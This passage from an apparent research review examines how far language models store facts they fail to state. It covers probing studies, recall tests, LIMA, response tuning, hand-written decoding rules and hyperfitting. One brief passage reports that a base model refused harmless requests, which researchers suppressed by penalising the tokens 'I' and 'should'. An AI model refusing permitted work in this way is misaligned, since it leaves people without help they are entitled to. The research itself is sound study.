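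One of the questions was which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus made by Volvo Buses. BMW makes an engine with the same number. The table shows the scores from the post-trained Gemma-2-9B.

| Answer | Correct? | Probability of writing it | Probability of judging it correct | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
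| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| Pairs ranked correctly | | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

The probe gets a perfect score here, but it gives even the best answer a probability below one half and rates "Volvo" only slightly higher than "BMW Group".

The full study used about 1,700 questions on who someone is married to, who wrote a book, which label represents a musician and which company makes a product. The models were post-trained versions of Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B. Each model answered every question once with greedy decoding and 1,000 times at temperature 1, and another language model graded the answers. The team added the reference answer whenever it was missing from the samples, which happened for 64% of questions.

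In all twelve combinations of model and subject, the probe ranked more pairs correctly than the best output score did. The relative gap averaged 40% overall, 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. (A relative gap of 40% would mean, for example, 70% of pairs ranked correctly against 50%.) The best output score always came from asking the model to check an answer. These models could therefore often recognise a right answer that they were unlikely to write.

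For 56% of questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. For 9% of all questions, the model never produced the reference answer, yet the probe ranked it above every wrong answer. The figure was 7.2% when counting only questions where no other wording of the right answer had appeared either and the reference answer had a probability below 1%. Drawing more samples would be a poor remedy because most of these answers must be very rare. An answer with a probability of 0.3% has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in 1,000 draws, so most of them must have a lower probability than that.

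The probe helped only modestly in choosing among the answers the models wrote. Greedy decoding got 21.2% of questions right, and picking the sample with the highest probe score got 23.7%. Adding the reference answer to the list raised this to 32.0%, but that requires already having the answer. At least one sample was right for 44.3% of questions, so the probe scored a wrong answer highest on nearly half of the questions that had a right sample. Some of those right samples were probably lucky guesses, which a model can easily make in 1,000 attempts.

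A looser test gives much larger estimates. In *Are LLMs Really Not Knowledgeable?*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2024) checked whether the right answer was among a model's most likely next tokens. For LLAMA3-8B, the top token matched the answer on 17.2% of general-knowledge questions, and at least one of the top five matched on 57.9%. But they counted a token as a match if it shared three consecutive characters with the answer, so "New" would count as knowledge of Newark even if the model was about to write "New York". They also don't say whether the model was a base or post-trained version.

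Tao and colleagues also stopped the models from answering "unsure", which is a better test because the model has to write out the answer. On questions about the most popular subjects, this raised LLAMA3-8B's rate of correct answers from 9.8% to 13.6% and LLAMA3-70B's from 11.2% to 23.0%. So the models could correctly answer some of the questions they had answered with "unsure", but far fewer than the matching tokens suggest.

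### What a probe may have learned

A probe learns from labelled examples, so it can pick up anything that separates right from wrong answers, such as how easy the question is. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict from a question alone whether a model would answer it correctly. They used post-trained versions of Llama, Qwen and Gemma. Probes that read a different model's activations usually did about as well as probes that read the model's own. The models were right or wrong together on roughly 80% of the factual questions, so evidence that one would answer correctly was also good evidence that the others would.

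When Ashuach and colleagues looked only at questions where two models differed, a model's own activations had an advantage of about 5% on factual questions and none on mathematics. A model's activations do seem to contain some information about its own memory, but a probe can succeed mostly by using information about the question.

Gekhman and colleagues guarded against this by having their probe compare answers to the same question. They trained it on 2,000 separate questions that the model answered correctly, pairing each right answer with a wrong one. They also removed training facts that overlapped with the test set, so the probe couldn't memorise the test answers.

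It is harder to rule out that the probe relied on the wording of the answers. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, found that in the usual set-up, where a model writes free answers, a classifier using ten features of the visible text matched or beat the probes on new data. In Gekhman's training set, the right answers matched the dataset's reference answers exactly, while the wrong ones were sampled at a temperature of 2. The probe may have partly learned what a reference answer looks like. That would help it most in the cases behind the 9% figure, where Gekhman's team inserted a reference answer that the model had never written. The comparison with output probabilities doesn't rule this out, so the 9% estimate could be too high.

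Villuri and colleagues also object that information can look hidden when it is already in the model's output probabilities. They gave Qwen3-0.6B, a small post-trained model, 1,200 logical arguments, half of them valid, and asked whether each conclusion followed. The model answered "YES" every time, so it got 50% right. A probe separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.96, which means it scored a randomly chosen valid conclusion above a randomly chosen invalid one 96% of the time. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

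But the difference between the model's logits for "YES" and "NO" had an AUC of 0.89. The "YES" logit was higher for every argument, and by a wider margin for valid ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the difference is about 5 for valid conclusions and 3 for invalid ones. Greedy decoding prints "YES" whenever the difference is above zero, so it would print "YES" for both groups. Moving the cut-off to 4 would separate them. In the experiment, one adjusted cut-off raised accuracy to 81%, and four worked examples in the prompt had almost the same effect. In an 8-billion-parameter model, the probe's advantage over the logits was only 0.008.

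This objection doesn't overturn Gekhman's result, because moving a cut-off never changes a ranking. Gekhman's team also scored whether an answer was correct by comparing the model's logits for two options, much as the logic study did, and the probe still ranked factual answers better than that score. But the objection shows that anyone who finds a gap between a probe and a model's written answers should check the output probabilities before concluding that the knowledge is hidden inside the model.

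The gap also varies widely between tests. Park, Pyun and Jo (2026), in *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*, compared probes with the answers of post-trained Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the probes were about 20 percentage points more accurate than the models. On science, medicine and social science questions, the difference was between −0.6 and +0.2 points. One likely reason is that a multiple-choice question displays the right answer, so the model only has to recognise it.

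Even the large gaps may partly come from what the probes learned in training. In a test of social bias, "undetermined" was the right answer to about half of the questions. Llama chose it 13–27% of the time, and the probes chose it 38–51% of the time. A probe trained on such questions can learn that "undetermined" is often right, regardless of what the model has stored.

### Facts that return with their passage

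In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) compared what models write in different contexts instead of using probes. They tested 13 models, including the Gemini and GPT models of the time, on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. A fact counts as encoded if the model can reproduce it in its original setting. For example, they gave a model the opening of the article on the Scottish band Love and Money, cut off just before the name of the bassist, Bobby Paterson. Because post-trained models don't always continue a text as expected, the model could also pass by answering a question placed after the same passage.

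To test recall, the team removed the passage and asked four questions. Two asked for the bassist's name, and two gave his name and asked for the band. The model wrote eight answers to each question and passed the question if more than half of the gradable answers were right. A fact counted as known only if the model passed all four questions. The table gives the results as percentages of all facts. "Thinking" means the model writes intermediate text before its answer.

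| Model | Encoded | Encoded but not recalled without thinking | Encoded but not recalled even with thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro | 98.1 | 25.8 | 10.9 |
| GPT-5 | 95.3 | 33.7 | 12.2 |
| Gemma3-27B | 76.4 | 40.2 | 31.6 |
| Gemma3-4B | 42.9 | 32.5 | 28.9 |
| Gemma3-1B | 14.3 | 13.5 | 13.0 |

The smallest model fails mainly because it hasn't stored the facts. The strongest models have stored nearly all of them, so most of their errors come from failing to recall a stored fact. This is consistent with the singleton account, because the facts tested come from the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia articles, which other documents often repeat. The result would be very different for facts like a stranger's birthday.

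Part of the gap comes from the definitions, since a fact counts as encoded if the model passes either passage task, but as recalled only if it passes all four questions. A model with an independent 90% chance of passing each question would pass all four only 66% of the time. GPT-5 passed both questions in the original direction for 82.9% of the facts it had encoded, and all four for about 65%. Counting only the original direction, which is the one the passage test uses, would therefore cut its shortfall from about 35% of encoded facts to about 17%, which is still substantial.

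Recall was much worse for obscure facts. Gemini-3-Pro had encoded 99.5% of facts from the most viewed fifth of the pages and 94.5% from the least viewed fifth. It recalled 84.6% of the encoded facts from the popular pages and 63.3% of those from the obscure ones. So when a biography gets less accurate as it moves on to obscure details, the model may still have encoded some of those details.

Questions that reversed the original order were also harder. GPT-5's pass rate on encoded facts fell from 82.9% to 74%. But when the questions were multiple choice, reversed ones were no harder than direct ones, and they were easier for nine of the 13 models. The models could recognise the link in both directions but had more trouble producing it in reverse.

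In models trained to think, thinking recovered 40–65% of the encoded facts they had failed to recall directly, but less than 20% of the facts they had not encoded. Calderon and colleagues conclude that thinking mainly helps a model retrieve a stored fact, since these questions need no long chain of reasoning. Thinking also made these models' correct answers more consistent, which more varied answers alone would not do. Merely prompting the larger Gemma3 models to reason step by step made them more likely to get at least one of the eight answers right, but less likely to get nearly all of them right. The benefit may therefore depend on training that base models haven't had.

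The passage test closely resembles what a base model does in training. The model writes "encoded" facts when the right text comes before them, so they aren't hidden from its output. Someone using a base model can try to bring out a fact the same way, by writing the start of an encyclopedia entry instead of a question. Their version won't have the exact wording of the original, though, and Calderon and colleagues didn't test how well an imitation works.

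### Familiar and unfamiliar names

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found a signal in the base versions of Gemma 2 with 2 and 9 billion parameters that indicates when the model doesn't recognise a subject. They repeated the result on Llama 3.1 8B. Such a signal could make a model less misleading when it can't recall a fact.

They used sparse autoencoders, separate networks that break a model's activations into a combination of a few features from a large learned set. Each feature corresponds to a direction in activation space. They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs, and labelled a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and unknown if it got every fact wrong. Then they looked for features that were active on the last token of known names but not unknown ones, or the reverse.

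The best features worked across all four subjects and were in the middle layers of the network. One was active on known names, such as "Michael Jordan" and the film "12 Angry Men", and another on unknown names, such as "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men". On the titles of 283 songs released after the models' training data ended, the features for unknown names were more active and those for known names less active, as expected.

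A model doesn't always use the information that can be read from its activations, so Ferrando and colleagues changed the activations and observed the effects. In the post-trained chat version of Gemma 2 2B, strengthening the unknown-name feature made the model decline almost all of 100 questions about unknown subjects, as well as a question about a famous basketball player. Removing that feature's direction from the weights made refusals much rarer. Strengthening the known-name feature reduced refusals only slightly overall, but it made the model invent details about Wilson Brown, a player who doesn't exist.

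They also found a way the features could affect recall. Some attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, carry facts from a name to the place where the answer begins. These heads attend less to unfamiliar names. Strengthening the unknown-name feature made them attend less to familiar names too.

This is better evidence than a probe can give that the model uses the signal, although the changes were around twice the size of the activations themselves and the effects were weaker in the bigger models. The features came from autoencoders trained on the base model, yet they controlled refusals in the chat model, so post-training seems to have connected an existing signal to a new behaviour. A base model has the signal, but nobody has trained it to decline when a name is unfamiliar.

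Familiarity is a rough guide to accuracy, because a model can recognise a player and still get his birthplace wrong. The team looked for features that separate right answers from wrong ones only in chat models. In an earlier model, Gemma 2B, the best such feature had an AUC of 0.73. It was also active on ordinary phrases about missing information, such as a fire whose cause "remains under investigation".

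*Internal Knowledge Without External Expression* (2026) tested a model trained only to predict Classical Chinese text. Across 92 items, the model's perplexity was 2.39 times higher on made-up historical events than on real ones. This internal knowledge grew with training, but the model didn't express more uncertainty. It used more expressions of doubt when answering questions whose answers it had learned, because such phrases are a matter of style in classical texts. The higher perplexity might partly reflect unusual names or wording in the made-up events, so it isn't proof that the model had stored the history. But the result fits the account of why base models rarely write "I don't know".

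### What carries over to base models

Gekhman and Calderon both studied post-trained models, so their percentages don't apply directly to base models. The stored facts probably come mostly from pretraining, so a base model likely also contains facts it fails to write. Post-training could narrow or widen the gap between what a model stores and what it writes. It teaches a model to answer questions, which should make stored facts easier to retrieve, but Calderon and colleagues mention that learning new facts at that stage may interfere with the use of old ones.

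A base model's failure to answer a question is also harder to interpret, because the model may have continued the text with another question. A production test that doesn't control for this will underestimate what the model knows. The test is fairer if the model has to supply the fact at the end of a suitable passage or after a few worked examples.

Ranking is easier to apply, because it doesn't require the model to answer anything. Base models can already match responses to instructions by probability, and the same method works for facts. For example, one can compare the probabilities of "Volvo Buses" and "BMW" after the words "The Volvo B58 is a bus made by". This prompt includes the fact that the B58 is a bus, which the original question left out, so a model might rank the two correctly and still get the question wrong.

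## How little training makes a base model answer

A base model may contain a fact but not state it when asked, because it often follows a question with something other than an answer. Researchers can test this with a small finetune. If finetuning on a few hundred poems makes a model answer questions about geography, the model must already have contained those facts.

### A thousand examples, or three

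Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *LIMA*, finetuned the 65-billion-parameter base version of LLaMA on 1,000 prompts and responses, totalling about 750,000 tokens. Three quarters of the examples came from web forums and a how-to site. The team wrote another 200 in a uniform, helpful tone and took the last 50 from an existing collection of tasks. People compared the resulting model, also called LIMA, with the commercial models of April 2023 on 300 prompts. They judged LIMA's reply as good or better in 43% of comparisons with GPT-4, 58% with Google's Bard and 65% with OpenAI's DaVinci003. LIMA did better than a copy of the same base model finetuned on 52,000 examples.

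Zhou and colleagues concluded that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that post-training mainly teaches it which format to use with a user. They called this the superficial alignment hypothesis. In terms of the document mixture, post-training would change $p(d \mid \text{prompt})$, the probability of each type of document, but would barely change what the model can write within each type.

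Good replies are only indirect evidence for this, so Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, compared base and post-trained models token by token. They had the chat version of Llama-2-7B write a response, always choosing its most likely token. At each position, they gave the base version the same text so far and checked where it ranked the token the chat version had picked. Over 1,000 prompts, the base model ranked that token first 77.7% of the time and in its top three 92.2% of the time. The tokens it ranked lower were mostly stylistic, such as "Thank", "However" and "Remember", or belonged to refusals and safety warnings. The two models also agreed more as the response went on.

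The base model wouldn't have written 77.7% of the response by itself, though. It predicted each token from the chat model's preceding text, whose opening had already established what kind of document this was. Even with that help, if the disagreements were spread randomly, the two models would agree on every token in only about 8% of ten-token stretches.

Lin and colleagues then tried to supply the opening with a prompt alone. Their method, URIAL, adds a description of a helpful assistant and three worked examples, totaling 1,011 tokens, before the user's question. OpenAI's models scored the replies from 1 to 5 on six qualities, and the table shows the averages.

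| Base model | Plain question template | URIAL prompt | Post-trained version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 |
| Mistral-7B | not reported | 4.63 | 4.44 |
| Llama-2-70B | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 |

Llama-2-7B's score for factual accuracy, one of the six qualities, rose from 3.14 to 4.16, although its weights were the same and the three examples were unrelated to most of the questions. Some of that rise may have come from the judge giving higher scores to well-organised answers. The prompted models still did much worse than OpenAI's on coding and mathematics.

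### Training on responses alone

A worked example shows a model both what a good response looks like and which response goes with which instruction. Hewitt and colleagues removed the second kind of information by deleting every instruction from the LIMA dataset and training base models on the 1,030 responses, each after an empty user turn. They then tested the models on real instructions.

The resulting Llama-2-7B won 43.3% of its comparisons with a copy trained on the full pairs, up from 2.4% for the base model, where 50% would mean equal quality. For OLMo-7B, the rate rose from 4.7% to 43.7%.

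Instructions might still have influenced the training in two obvious ways. First, some responses begin by restating the question. GPT-4 found 99 of these and rewrote them without the restatement, and OLMo-7B's win rate barely changed, at 43.3%. Second, the tags around each turn contained the words "user" and "assistant", which a model might associate with chat transcripts. With the letters A and B instead, Llama-2-7B's win rate was still 41.8%.

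An, Kim and Kim (2024) independently found much the same in *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models*, using newer base models and human judges. The judges rated 84% of the responses from a response-tuned Gemma-2-2B acceptable, and 90% of those from the 9-billion-parameter version.

An and colleagues also mixed refusals into the training responses, again without the requests that had prompted them. The models learned to refuse unsafe requests almost as often as models trained on request-response pairs, although they needed more examples. The training data didn't show which requests were unsafe, but the refusals explained the policy behind them, so a model could infer what sort of request each refusal answered.

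Training on instruction-response pairs still helps a model follow detailed instructions. On a test that splits each instruction into separate requirements, Llama-3.1-8B met 77% of them after training on pairs and 69% after training on responses alone. When asked to write physics questions, each followed by keywords separated by semicolons, the model trained on responses alone put the keywords first and separated them with commas.

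### Poems, recipes, code and chess

If the instructions aren't needed, perhaps the model just has to learn what a good response looks like. To test this, Hewitt and colleagues finetuned one copy of each base model on each of five datasets whose responses would be bad answers to almost everything: 571 poems, 1,000 recipes, 374 short Python programs, 1,000 solutions to arithmetic word problems and 1,000 chess games, each with a matching request or heading. They then gave every copy the usual mix of instructions. The table shows win rates against the model trained on LIMA's pairs.

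| Finetuned on | Llama-2-7B | OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (base model) | 2.4% | 4.7% |
| Arithmetic problems | 23.7% | 30.3% |
| Poems | 22.9% | 21.9% |
| Python programs | 16.9% | 10.4% |
| Recipes | 14.6% | 21.5% |
| Chess games | 2.1% | 6.3% |

A model trained only on poems can still answer questions without writing verse. When someone asked how the US states got their names, copies each trained on one kind of text (poems, recipes, programs or arithmetic) all wrote ordinary prose or lists about the states. The training left small traces. The recipe model began its answer with a hyphen, as its recipes did, and the arithmetic model often ended with four hash signs and a number, the format of final answers in its training data. The arithmetic model fully adopted the arithmetic style only when an instruction closely resembled an arithmetic problem.

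The chess model replied to almost everything with a chess game. Hewitt and colleagues suspect this is partly because nearly all chess games open with one of a few moves. Training on them makes those first tokens extremely likely whatever the prompt, and once the model has written "1. e4", it continues the game. A poem can open with almost any word, so after training on poems, the first token still depends on the instruction.

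These models can't have learned about US states from poems or recipes, so the information must have come from pretraining, but some of it was wrong. One answer correctly traced Georgia's name to King George II, while another traced it to "the King of Georgia" and Kentucky's to a Colonel James Kent. The finetune got the models to write about the question, but they made up some of the details.

### Why the right answer comes out

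Training on responses alone most likely works because the base model can already match responses to instructions. In the ranking test described earlier, the base Llama-2-7B did so in 80.4% of cases, slightly more often than after tuning. It still rarely answers, probably because it ranks some other kind of text above both the matching response and the mismatched one.

The table uses invented numbers to show how this could work. Suppose training on responses makes every answer-like text 1,000 times more likely relative to all other text, whichever instruction it belongs to.

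| Continuation of "Give me a recipe for tiramisu" | Base model | After training on responses |
|---|---|---|
| Not an answer, such as another request | 97.9% | 4.5% |
| A recipe for tiramisu | 2.0% | 91.0% |
| An answer to some other request | 0.1% | 4.5% |

Before training, this model would have produced the tiramisu recipe once in 50 samples, and now the recipe is the most likely continuation. It is still 20 times as likely as an unrelated answer, so the training has taught the model nothing about tiramisu, or even about which answers go with which requests.

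The experiment measured only the ranking of the two answers. Base models seldom write a usable response when they pick the most likely token each time, so Hewitt and colleagues inferred that some other text outranks both answers. The 80.4% is also hard to interpret on its own. The test compared the probabilities of whole responses, and longer responses tend to have lower probabilities because they have more tokens, so the model may have failed some comparisons only because the wrong response was shorter. On the other hand, ranking the right response above one random response is much easier than ranking it above every plausible one.

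This account explains the poetry result less well, because training on poems makes poems more likely, not answers in general. Poems, recipes and programs may share some feature with good answers that lists of requests and forum boilerplate lack, such as starting immediately on the requested content.

### Three rules written by hand

If so many different kinds of training produce answers, the change they make to the probabilities may be simple. Hewitt and colleagues checked by writing the change themselves. They gave each token $w$ a score $r(w, x)$ that depends on the text so far, $x$, and combined the scores with the base model's probabilities:

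$$p_a(w \mid x) = \frac{p_{\text{base}}(w \mid x)\; e^{\,r(w, x)}}{Z(x)}$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. A score of $+1$ makes a token 2.7 times as likely relative to a token with a score of zero, and a score of $-5$ makes it about 150 times less likely. Three rules set the scores:

- The end-of-document token gets a score of 15 times the length of the response divided by 250. This makes ending about 1.8 times as likely after 10 tokens, 400 times after 100 and three million times after 250.
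- Every token that the response has already used gets $-1.5$, which cuts its relative probability to 22%.
- Fifteen tokens get fixed scores. Angle brackets lose 4, to stop the model from copying the tags around each turn. "I" loses 5 and "should" loses 6, because the base model tended to use such words to refuse harmless requests. List markers, headings, line breaks and the exclamation mark gain 1.

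With these rules, the base Llama-2-7B won 24.4% of its comparisons with the LIMA-trained copy, about the same as after finetuning on arithmetic or poems. Removing any one of the three rules lowered the rate, to 10.4% without the rule about ending, 14.3% without the one about repetition and 16.3% without the fixed scores.

None of these rules contains information about any subject, so whatever the answers got right came from the base model. But the answers weren't very good. When asked how the US states got their names, the adapted model described the country's size, population and early European settlers, which is roughly on topic but doesn't answer the question. The rules also took some skill to write, since the team adjusted them by hand on a separate set of 56 instructions.

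The rule about ending had the largest effect. This fits the fact that a base model that starts well often drifts or loops later, so a judge may prefer the first 150 words of a completion to the first 500.

### Training until the loss is nearly zero

A small finetune can also stop a base model from looping, without teaching it to answer anything. In *The Hyperfitting Phenomenon*, Carlsson, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained four language models on 2,000 passages of fiction, each 256 tokens long, going through them 20 times until the training loss was close to zero. They called this hyperfitting. Developers normally stop long before this point, because the model starts to memorise the examples and its loss on other text rises.

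They tested the models on 300 passages from Wikipedia, fiction and BBC News. They gave each model the first 32 tokens of a passage and had it generate the next 224. People then compared the model's text with the original continuation, and did not have to pick a single winner. The first three columns of the table give the share of comparisons in which they liked the model's text at least as much as the original.

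| Model | Greedy, before | Random sampling, before | Greedy, after hyperfitting | Distinct tokens, before → after (greedy) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama 1.1B | 4.9% | 21.1% | 34.3% | 17.0% → 60.0% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 17.1% | 35.6% | 45.2% | 32.2% → 60.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.6% | 38.5% | 42.9% | 34.5% → 62.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 34.4% | not tested | 52.4% | 50.6% → 61.6% |

The last column measures repetition as the share of distinct tokens among the final 96. For the human originals it was 73.8%. Random sampling, the usual remedy for loops, used a temperature of 0.7 with top-p and top-k truncation. Hyperfitting beat it even with the most likely token chosen every time.

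The models rarely copied the fiction they were trained on. Fewer than 2% of their texts shared a run of more than ten tokens with the training passages, and blocking such copying hardly changed the ratings. The subject of the training text didn't seem to matter in any obvious way either. A Llama 3.1 8B trained on news continued all three kinds of text, including fiction, better than one trained on fiction.

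Hyperfitted models predict human text very poorly. Llama 3.1 8B's perplexity on the test passages rose from 13 to 103 after hyperfitting. The average probability it gave its top token rose from 48% to 74%, and was just as high when that token was wrong. In one news passage, it gave "Manchester" a probability near zero, then gave "United" 93% once "Manchester" was in the context.

To explain why the text improves while the loss gets worse, Carlsson and colleagues point out that log loss depends on the probability of the right token, not its rank. Suppose two models each give the right next token a probability of 0.4. One gives 0.5 to a word it has just used, and the other spreads the remaining 0.6 over many words. Both have a loss of 0.92, but under greedy decoding the first repeats itself and the second picks the right token. When the right token's probability is above one half (a loss below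 0.69), no other token can rank higher. Training to a very low loss therefore forces the right token into first place throughout the training passages. Carlsson and colleagues hypothesize that the model learns from this to rank good tokens first in general, which they call top-rank encouragement.

*Beyond Temperature* (Li, Ding and colleagues, 2026) found that a hyperfitted TinyLlama picked the original model's top token 60.9% of the time, a token the original ranked second to tenth 26.2% of the time, and a lower-ranked token 12.9% of the time. Lowering the temperature can't reorder tokens this way, because it never changes which token ranks first.

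They also tried to copy the effect with fixed scores, much like the fifteen fixed scores in Hewitt's adapter. They found the 500 tokens that had risen most in rank and added their average increase in logits to the original model. This made repetition worse at every strength they tried. So avoiding loops seems to require promoting different tokens in different contexts, whereas a few fixed scores go some way towards producing answers. (Hewitt's adapter needed a separate rule for repetition, and that rule did depend on the text so far.)

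Most of the change was in the last layers of the network, and training small added matrices in only the final five layers removed much of the repetition. The result varies across models. In one test with Qwen2.5-1.5B, training all the weights left repeated word pairs almost as common as before (65% against 66%), while training only the added matrices cut them to about 21–25%. Neither paper measured whether the text was true, so a hyperfitted model that no longer repeats "former" may still make up the details of a person's career, with more variety.

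### How superficial is post-training?

Most of this apparent support for the superficial alignment hypothesis comes from judges who compare how good two replies look. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) showed in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* that such comparisons can be misleading. They finetuned one copy of the base Llama-3-8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 school mathematics problems with solutions. On new mathematics problems, the LIMA copy got 14.7% right and the mathematics copy 46.5%. But when GPT-4o judged which copy's reply was better, it chose the LIMA copy's 84.4% of the time and the mathematics copy's 0.24%.

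The win rates for response tuning, poems and the three rules come from the same kind of judge. They are good evidence that a model has begun to write answers, but only weak evidence that the answers are correct.

Raghavendra and colleagues also varied the number of examples. Accuracy $P$ grew with the number of examples $D$ roughly as

$$P \propto D^{1/b}$$

where $b$ depends on the model and the task, so each doubling of the data multiplied accuracy by the same factor. When they sorted the wrong answers by type, errors of format had almost levelled off after 100 examples, but errors of reasoning kept falling up to the full 7,500. They concluded that the hypothesis is at best an oversimplification.

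The extra examples may not have taught the models to reason. An and colleagues gave the untuned Llama-3.1-8B eight worked solutions in its prompt, and it solved 55.7% of problems from the same test. The slightly older Llama model reached only 46.5% after training on 1,000 problems. The models and set-ups differ, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable, but much of the apparent learning may be the model getting better at using an ability it already had. After An and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on 52,000 instruction pairs, its score fell to 51.0%.

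Part of the disagreement comes from the word "superficial", which had no agreed definition. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, propose measuring how much information someone has to add to a model before it performs well. For a task $T$, a target score $\delta$ and a model with weights $\theta$, they define

$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \{\,\text{length}(P) : \text{score}(P_\theta) \ge \delta\,\}$$

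This is the length in bits of the shortest program that reaches the target when it can use the model. The program has to include any prompt, training examples or new weights it needs. It can use the model to compress text, so a token the model gives a probability of one half takes one bit, and one with a probability of one in a thousand takes about ten. Examples the model already predicts well therefore add little to the program's length. No one can compute the true minimum, so the team searched for short programs, and every length they report is an upper limit.

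Without adaptation, the three base models in the study solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of school mathematics problems. Adapting the largest, Olmo3-32B, with a program of 4,358 bits, less than a page of plain text, raised its score to 72.2%. A program of about 150 kilobytes raised it to 78.4%.

Reaching a model's best score could take a far larger program. SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, stopped improving at mathematics only when the program reached 6.2 gigabytes, about the size of the model itself. After full post-training, programs of around a kilobyte were enough for both SmolLM3 and Olmo3-7B to come close to their best scores. Those best scores were also higher, with SmolLM3's rising from 58.4% to 82.8% in mathematics and from 49.6% to 70.5% in following precise instructions. Post-training had included training data for both tests, which may account for some of the improvement.

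Under this definition, the two views are mostly compatible. On many tasks, a base model needs only a little information to make most of the improvement, as Zhou and colleagues thought, but the rest can take a great deal, as Raghavendra and colleagues found.

The way developers finetune also makes a difference. Ghosh, Evuru and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at the Limitations of Instruction Tuning*, compared full finetuning with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them. In Llama-2 models trained with LoRA, the probabilities changed mostly in the first 5% of each sentence, and the rest followed the base model closely. Using up to 326 times as many examples made no significant difference to quality. Full finetuning changed the probabilities throughout the sentence and led to more false statements, often with words borrowed from similar training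 examples. (Whether finetuning on a subject's facts can add knowledge is a separate question.)

Post-training can bring out latent knowledge, but it can also make a model worse at using information it still represents. *Represented but misread* (2026) reports that post-training made models worse at judging whether an AI wrote a text, though it largely preserved their internal representation of the text. The cause lay partly in the early layers, which affected how the models drew on the text when processing the question. In some models, including Gemma 3, less of the relevant information reached the position where the answer begins.

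The age of the models matters as well. LIMA, URIAL and Hewitt's experiments used base models from 2023 and early 2024, and Lin and colleagues still expected mathematics, coding and interactive agents to need finetuning. Newer base models have often seen instruction data in pretraining, so a small finetune may just bring back training they have already had. Partly for this reason, Hewitt and colleagues used OLMo-7B, whose developers hadn't deliberately included such data. It gave similar results to Llama-2-7B. Vergara-Browne and colleagues took their base models from the end of the first stage of pretraining, before any midtraining.

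Neither choice removes the questions and answers that people post on the web. An and colleagues suggest that base models learn from this kind of text, such as Stack Exchange threads, to link instructions with responses. Zhou and colleagues took 400 of LIMA's 1,000 training examples from Stack Exchange, so the training may have worked partly by making the model more likely to produce a familiar kind of page.

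## Whether finetuning on a topic reveals knowledge or adds it

Finetuning on poems can't teach a model about US states, but it is harder to tell where a model's facts came from when the finetuning texts cover the same subject as the test. Suppose someone finetunes a base model on 500 articles about lighthouses, and it then writes an accurate page about a lighthouse on the Scottish coast. It may have learned those facts in pretraining or from the articles.

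If a fact is arbitrary and doesn't appear in the finetuning articles, a model that states it correctly must have learned it before finetuning. For example, the year a particular lighthouse opened can't be inferred from articles about other lighthouses. But a model can learn a pattern from the articles and use it to state facts they don't contain. One family, the Stevensons, designed most of Scotland's lighthouses, so a model could learn to name a Stevenson every time and usually be right. Similarly, a model trained on 500 multiplication problems may solve a new one because it has learned to multiply.

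A fair test therefore counts only facts that the finetuning texts neither state nor imply. It also compares the finetuned model with two others. The first is a copy finetuned on the same amount of text about another subject, such as beetles. If that copy writes equally well about lighthouses, the improvement came from something other than the subject of the texts, such as fewer loops. The second is the original model with a good prompt. If an encyclopedia heading or a few worked examples bring out the same facts, the original model already knew them.

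### Topic, style and fact

Zhang and Wu (2024), in *Dissecting Learning and Forgetting in Language Model Finetuning*, measured how quickly a model picks up the topic, style and facts of its finetuning texts. They finetuned the base models GPT-2 XL and Llama 2 (7 and 13 billion parameters) on up to a million biomedical abstracts. They also had ChatGPT rewrite 1,000 abstracts, changing only the topic, the style or the facts each time. For example, ChatGPT turned an abstract about myeloid sarcoma, a rare cancer, into three versions: one about financial fraud with the same structure, a chatty one with the same facts, and one about an invented "femoral carcinoma".

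If two versions $x_A$ and $x_B$ of a document differ only in style, everything else about them roughly cancels when you compare their probabilities. Over $N$ such pairs,

$$\log \frac{p(\text{style}_A \mid \text{topic})}{p(\text{style}_B \mid \text{topic})} \approx \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \frac{p(x_A^i)}{p(x_B^i)}$$

If finetuning raises this number when academic versions of a text are compared with chatty ones, the model has shifted towards academic writing. The same comparison works for biomedical text against text on other topics, and for true facts against altered ones.

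Most of the improvement in predicting biomedical abstracts came from learning their topic and style, and only a small part came from learning facts. The shift in topic and style was strongest in the first ten tokens of a text, where the models learned it from 1,000 to 10,000 abstracts. Later in the text it was weaker but kept growing with more data. In Llama 2 7B, training 0.02% of the parameters, about 1.4 million, shifted topic and style roughly as much as training all of them. The model learned facts slowly, and on the larger training sets it learned far fewer when most of its parameters were frozen. A higher learning rate strengthened the shift in topic and style but didn't help the model learn facts.

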